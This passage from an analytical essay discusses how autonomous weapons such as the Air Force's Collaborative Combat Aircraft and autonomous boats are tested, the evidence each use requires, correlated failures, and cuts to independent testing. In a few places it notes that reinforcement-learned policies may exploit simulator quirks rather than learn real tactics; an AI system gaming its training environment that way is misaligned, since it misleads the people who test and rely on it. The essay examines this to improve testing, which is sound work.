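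Outsiders have also lost easy access to the office's findings. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to the watchdog group POGO. The Pentagon described this as a security measure. In mid-August, anyone who knew the files' addresses could still open them on the same website, and POGO has republished them. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

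Amy Henninger, who became the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation in March 2026, told senators before her confirmation that she favoured more automation and closer integration of operational tests with developers' own tests (*Defense Daily's DOT&E Nominee Favors DT/OT Integration and Increased Automation*). Combining the tests could reveal a bad simulator earlier. It could also make the final check less independent if the same people choose the simulator, tune the policy and judge the result.

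### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters and carry weapons or sensors. In 2024 the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build the first versions. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October.

The programme separates the software that flies the aircraft from the mission software, which decides where to go and what to do there. In February 2026, the Air Force announced that it had put mission software from Collins Aerospace, part of RTX, on the YFQ-42A and software from Shield AI on the YFQ-44A. Both use a government-owned standard interface, so the Air Force can replace one company's software without redesigning the aircraft.

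Developers had tested autonomy software before these prototypes flew. General Atomics used an older uncrewed jet, the MQ-20 Avenger, as a substitute and combined its real flights with simulated aircraft. Like the X-62A flights, these tests can show that software controls an aircraft, follows commands and stays within limits, but not that it would win a real fight.

The standard interface also creates more combinations to test. Two aircraft and two mission programs make four pairs. An agent trained on one aircraft may misjudge how fast the other turns, so a successful flight by one pair is only partial evidence that the other three will work.

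The announcements of the first flights and the software integration did not include failure rates or compare simulated predictions with measured results. They also did not specify how much of the mission software came from reinforcement learning and how much engineers wrote as rules. Without this information, an outsider cannot judge the risk of a learned exploit or tell whether any simulator is accredited for testing these policies.

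Air Force officials have said that a person will authorise the use of weapons. This reduces the risk of an unwanted attack, but the person may still depend on the software to find and identify the target. The public may not learn how officials classified the aircraft. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

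### Four uses and the evidence each needs

The evidence that a learned tactic needs depends on what people will do with it:

| Use | Evidence needed | Harm if the tactic is an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| An idea for experts to examine | A recording and the simulator's settings | Wasted staff time |
| A training opponent | Expert confirmation that a real enemy could act this way | Crews prepare for the wrong threat |
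| A recommended tactic | Independent simulations, an adaptive opponent and live tests of the key facts | Lost battles and lives |
| Control of a weapon | All of the above, plus live evidence on failure rates and tested limits outside the policy | Attacks on the wrong targets, possibly many at once |

A training opponent needs to make trainees better at fighting real opponents, even if its win rate is inaccurate. Instructors can test this by training one group against the agent and another against the usual script, then having both groups face the same experienced human players. If the group trained against the agent does no better, it may have learned to defend against the simulator's quirks.

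A recommended tactic needs stronger evidence, but a human commander can still abandon it when something looks wrong. The recommendation should therefore state the conditions the tactic depends on, for example that the enemy's radar cannot detect boats more than 20 kilometres away. The commander can then check those conditions before using the tactic.

When a policy controls a weapon, testers have to measure wrongful attacks separately from the win rate. An autonomous boat could win 95% of its battles and still attack a civilian vessel once in every 200 encounters, and the win rate would not reflect these attacks unless the scoring counted civilian losses. Testers also have to check that any external limits, such as a device that prevents firing outside a permitted area, work when the policy fails.

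Using identical copies of a policy adds a further risk. Human crews make different mistakes on different days, but low sun could cause every boat in a squadron to make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of 100 boats has a 1% chance of a wrongful attack on a given evening. If the causes are independent, the chance of ten or more such attacks that evening is less than one in a million. If glare causes all the failures and occurs on one evening in a hundred, all 100 boats make a wrongful attack on that evening. Both cases average one wrongful attack per evening, so testing single boats would not reveal the difference.

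It also matters where an autonomous weapon is used. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are few objects to confuse them. He argues that they cannot replace human judgement in close ground combat, where a figure at a window may be hanging laundry or preparing to fire. His claim that more data cannot solve this problem is open to dispute, but a simulator of a missile approaching a ship over open water does have to represent far fewer kinds of behaviour than a simulator of a crowded street.

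### Field early or prove first

Supporters of early fielding can argue that an enemy changes faster than a long test programme. If the enemy alters its jamming every few weeks, two years of testing would show only that a policy could have beaten an earlier version of that enemy. Real use also provides information that no simulator contains. This reasoning fits the Pentagon's current plans. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new command must reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 and that its mission includes rapid production and adaptation of uncrewed systems. *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025) treats the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office as a chance to make testing faster and less bureaucratic, and cites a Senate proposal for an alternative testing pathway.

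Delay can also cause harm, since people continue to do dangerous work and make mistakes. Ramos's article begins with an attack he authorised in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, but the fire hit the wrong place and two American soldiers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome, although he opposes letting software make the decision. A fair test would therefore compare an autonomous weapon with the crews it would replace.

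Those who want stricter proof before fielding can point to the M16 rifle, which POGO cites as a weapon that jammed in combat after troops received it without adequate testing. An autonomous weapon could fail in ways that are harder to notice. An autonomous boat that sinks a fishing vessel at night may record a successful attack, and training the next version on that record would reinforce the mistake. An enemy may also withhold a countermeasure during small clashes and use it in a major battle. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warns that adversaries could deliberately trigger incidents with hastily fielded systems, and that the United States might lose access to bases in other countries as a result.

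The argument for learning from use is strongest when failures are easy to see and do little harm. A navy can get much of the benefit by running the boat's software without giving it control of the weapon. The software records which vessels it would attack, while a human crew makes the decisions and later establishes what each vessel was. If 20 boats each meet five vessels a day, they have 3,000 encounters in a month. If the software makes no mistakes and the encounters are independent, the upper bound on its rate of wrongful attacks in such traffic falls to 0.1%. Repeated meetings with the same ferry would provide less evidence, and peacetime traffic would not include an enemy trying to deceive the camera, so the navy would still need a red team to try that.

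GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) recommends a similar combination of early involvement by testers, repeated tests and feedback from users. This approach delays some testing until after fielding, so it requires people to examine the records and someone with the authority to withdraw a faulty version. Cutting independent testers while fielding weapons sooner makes both harder to provide.
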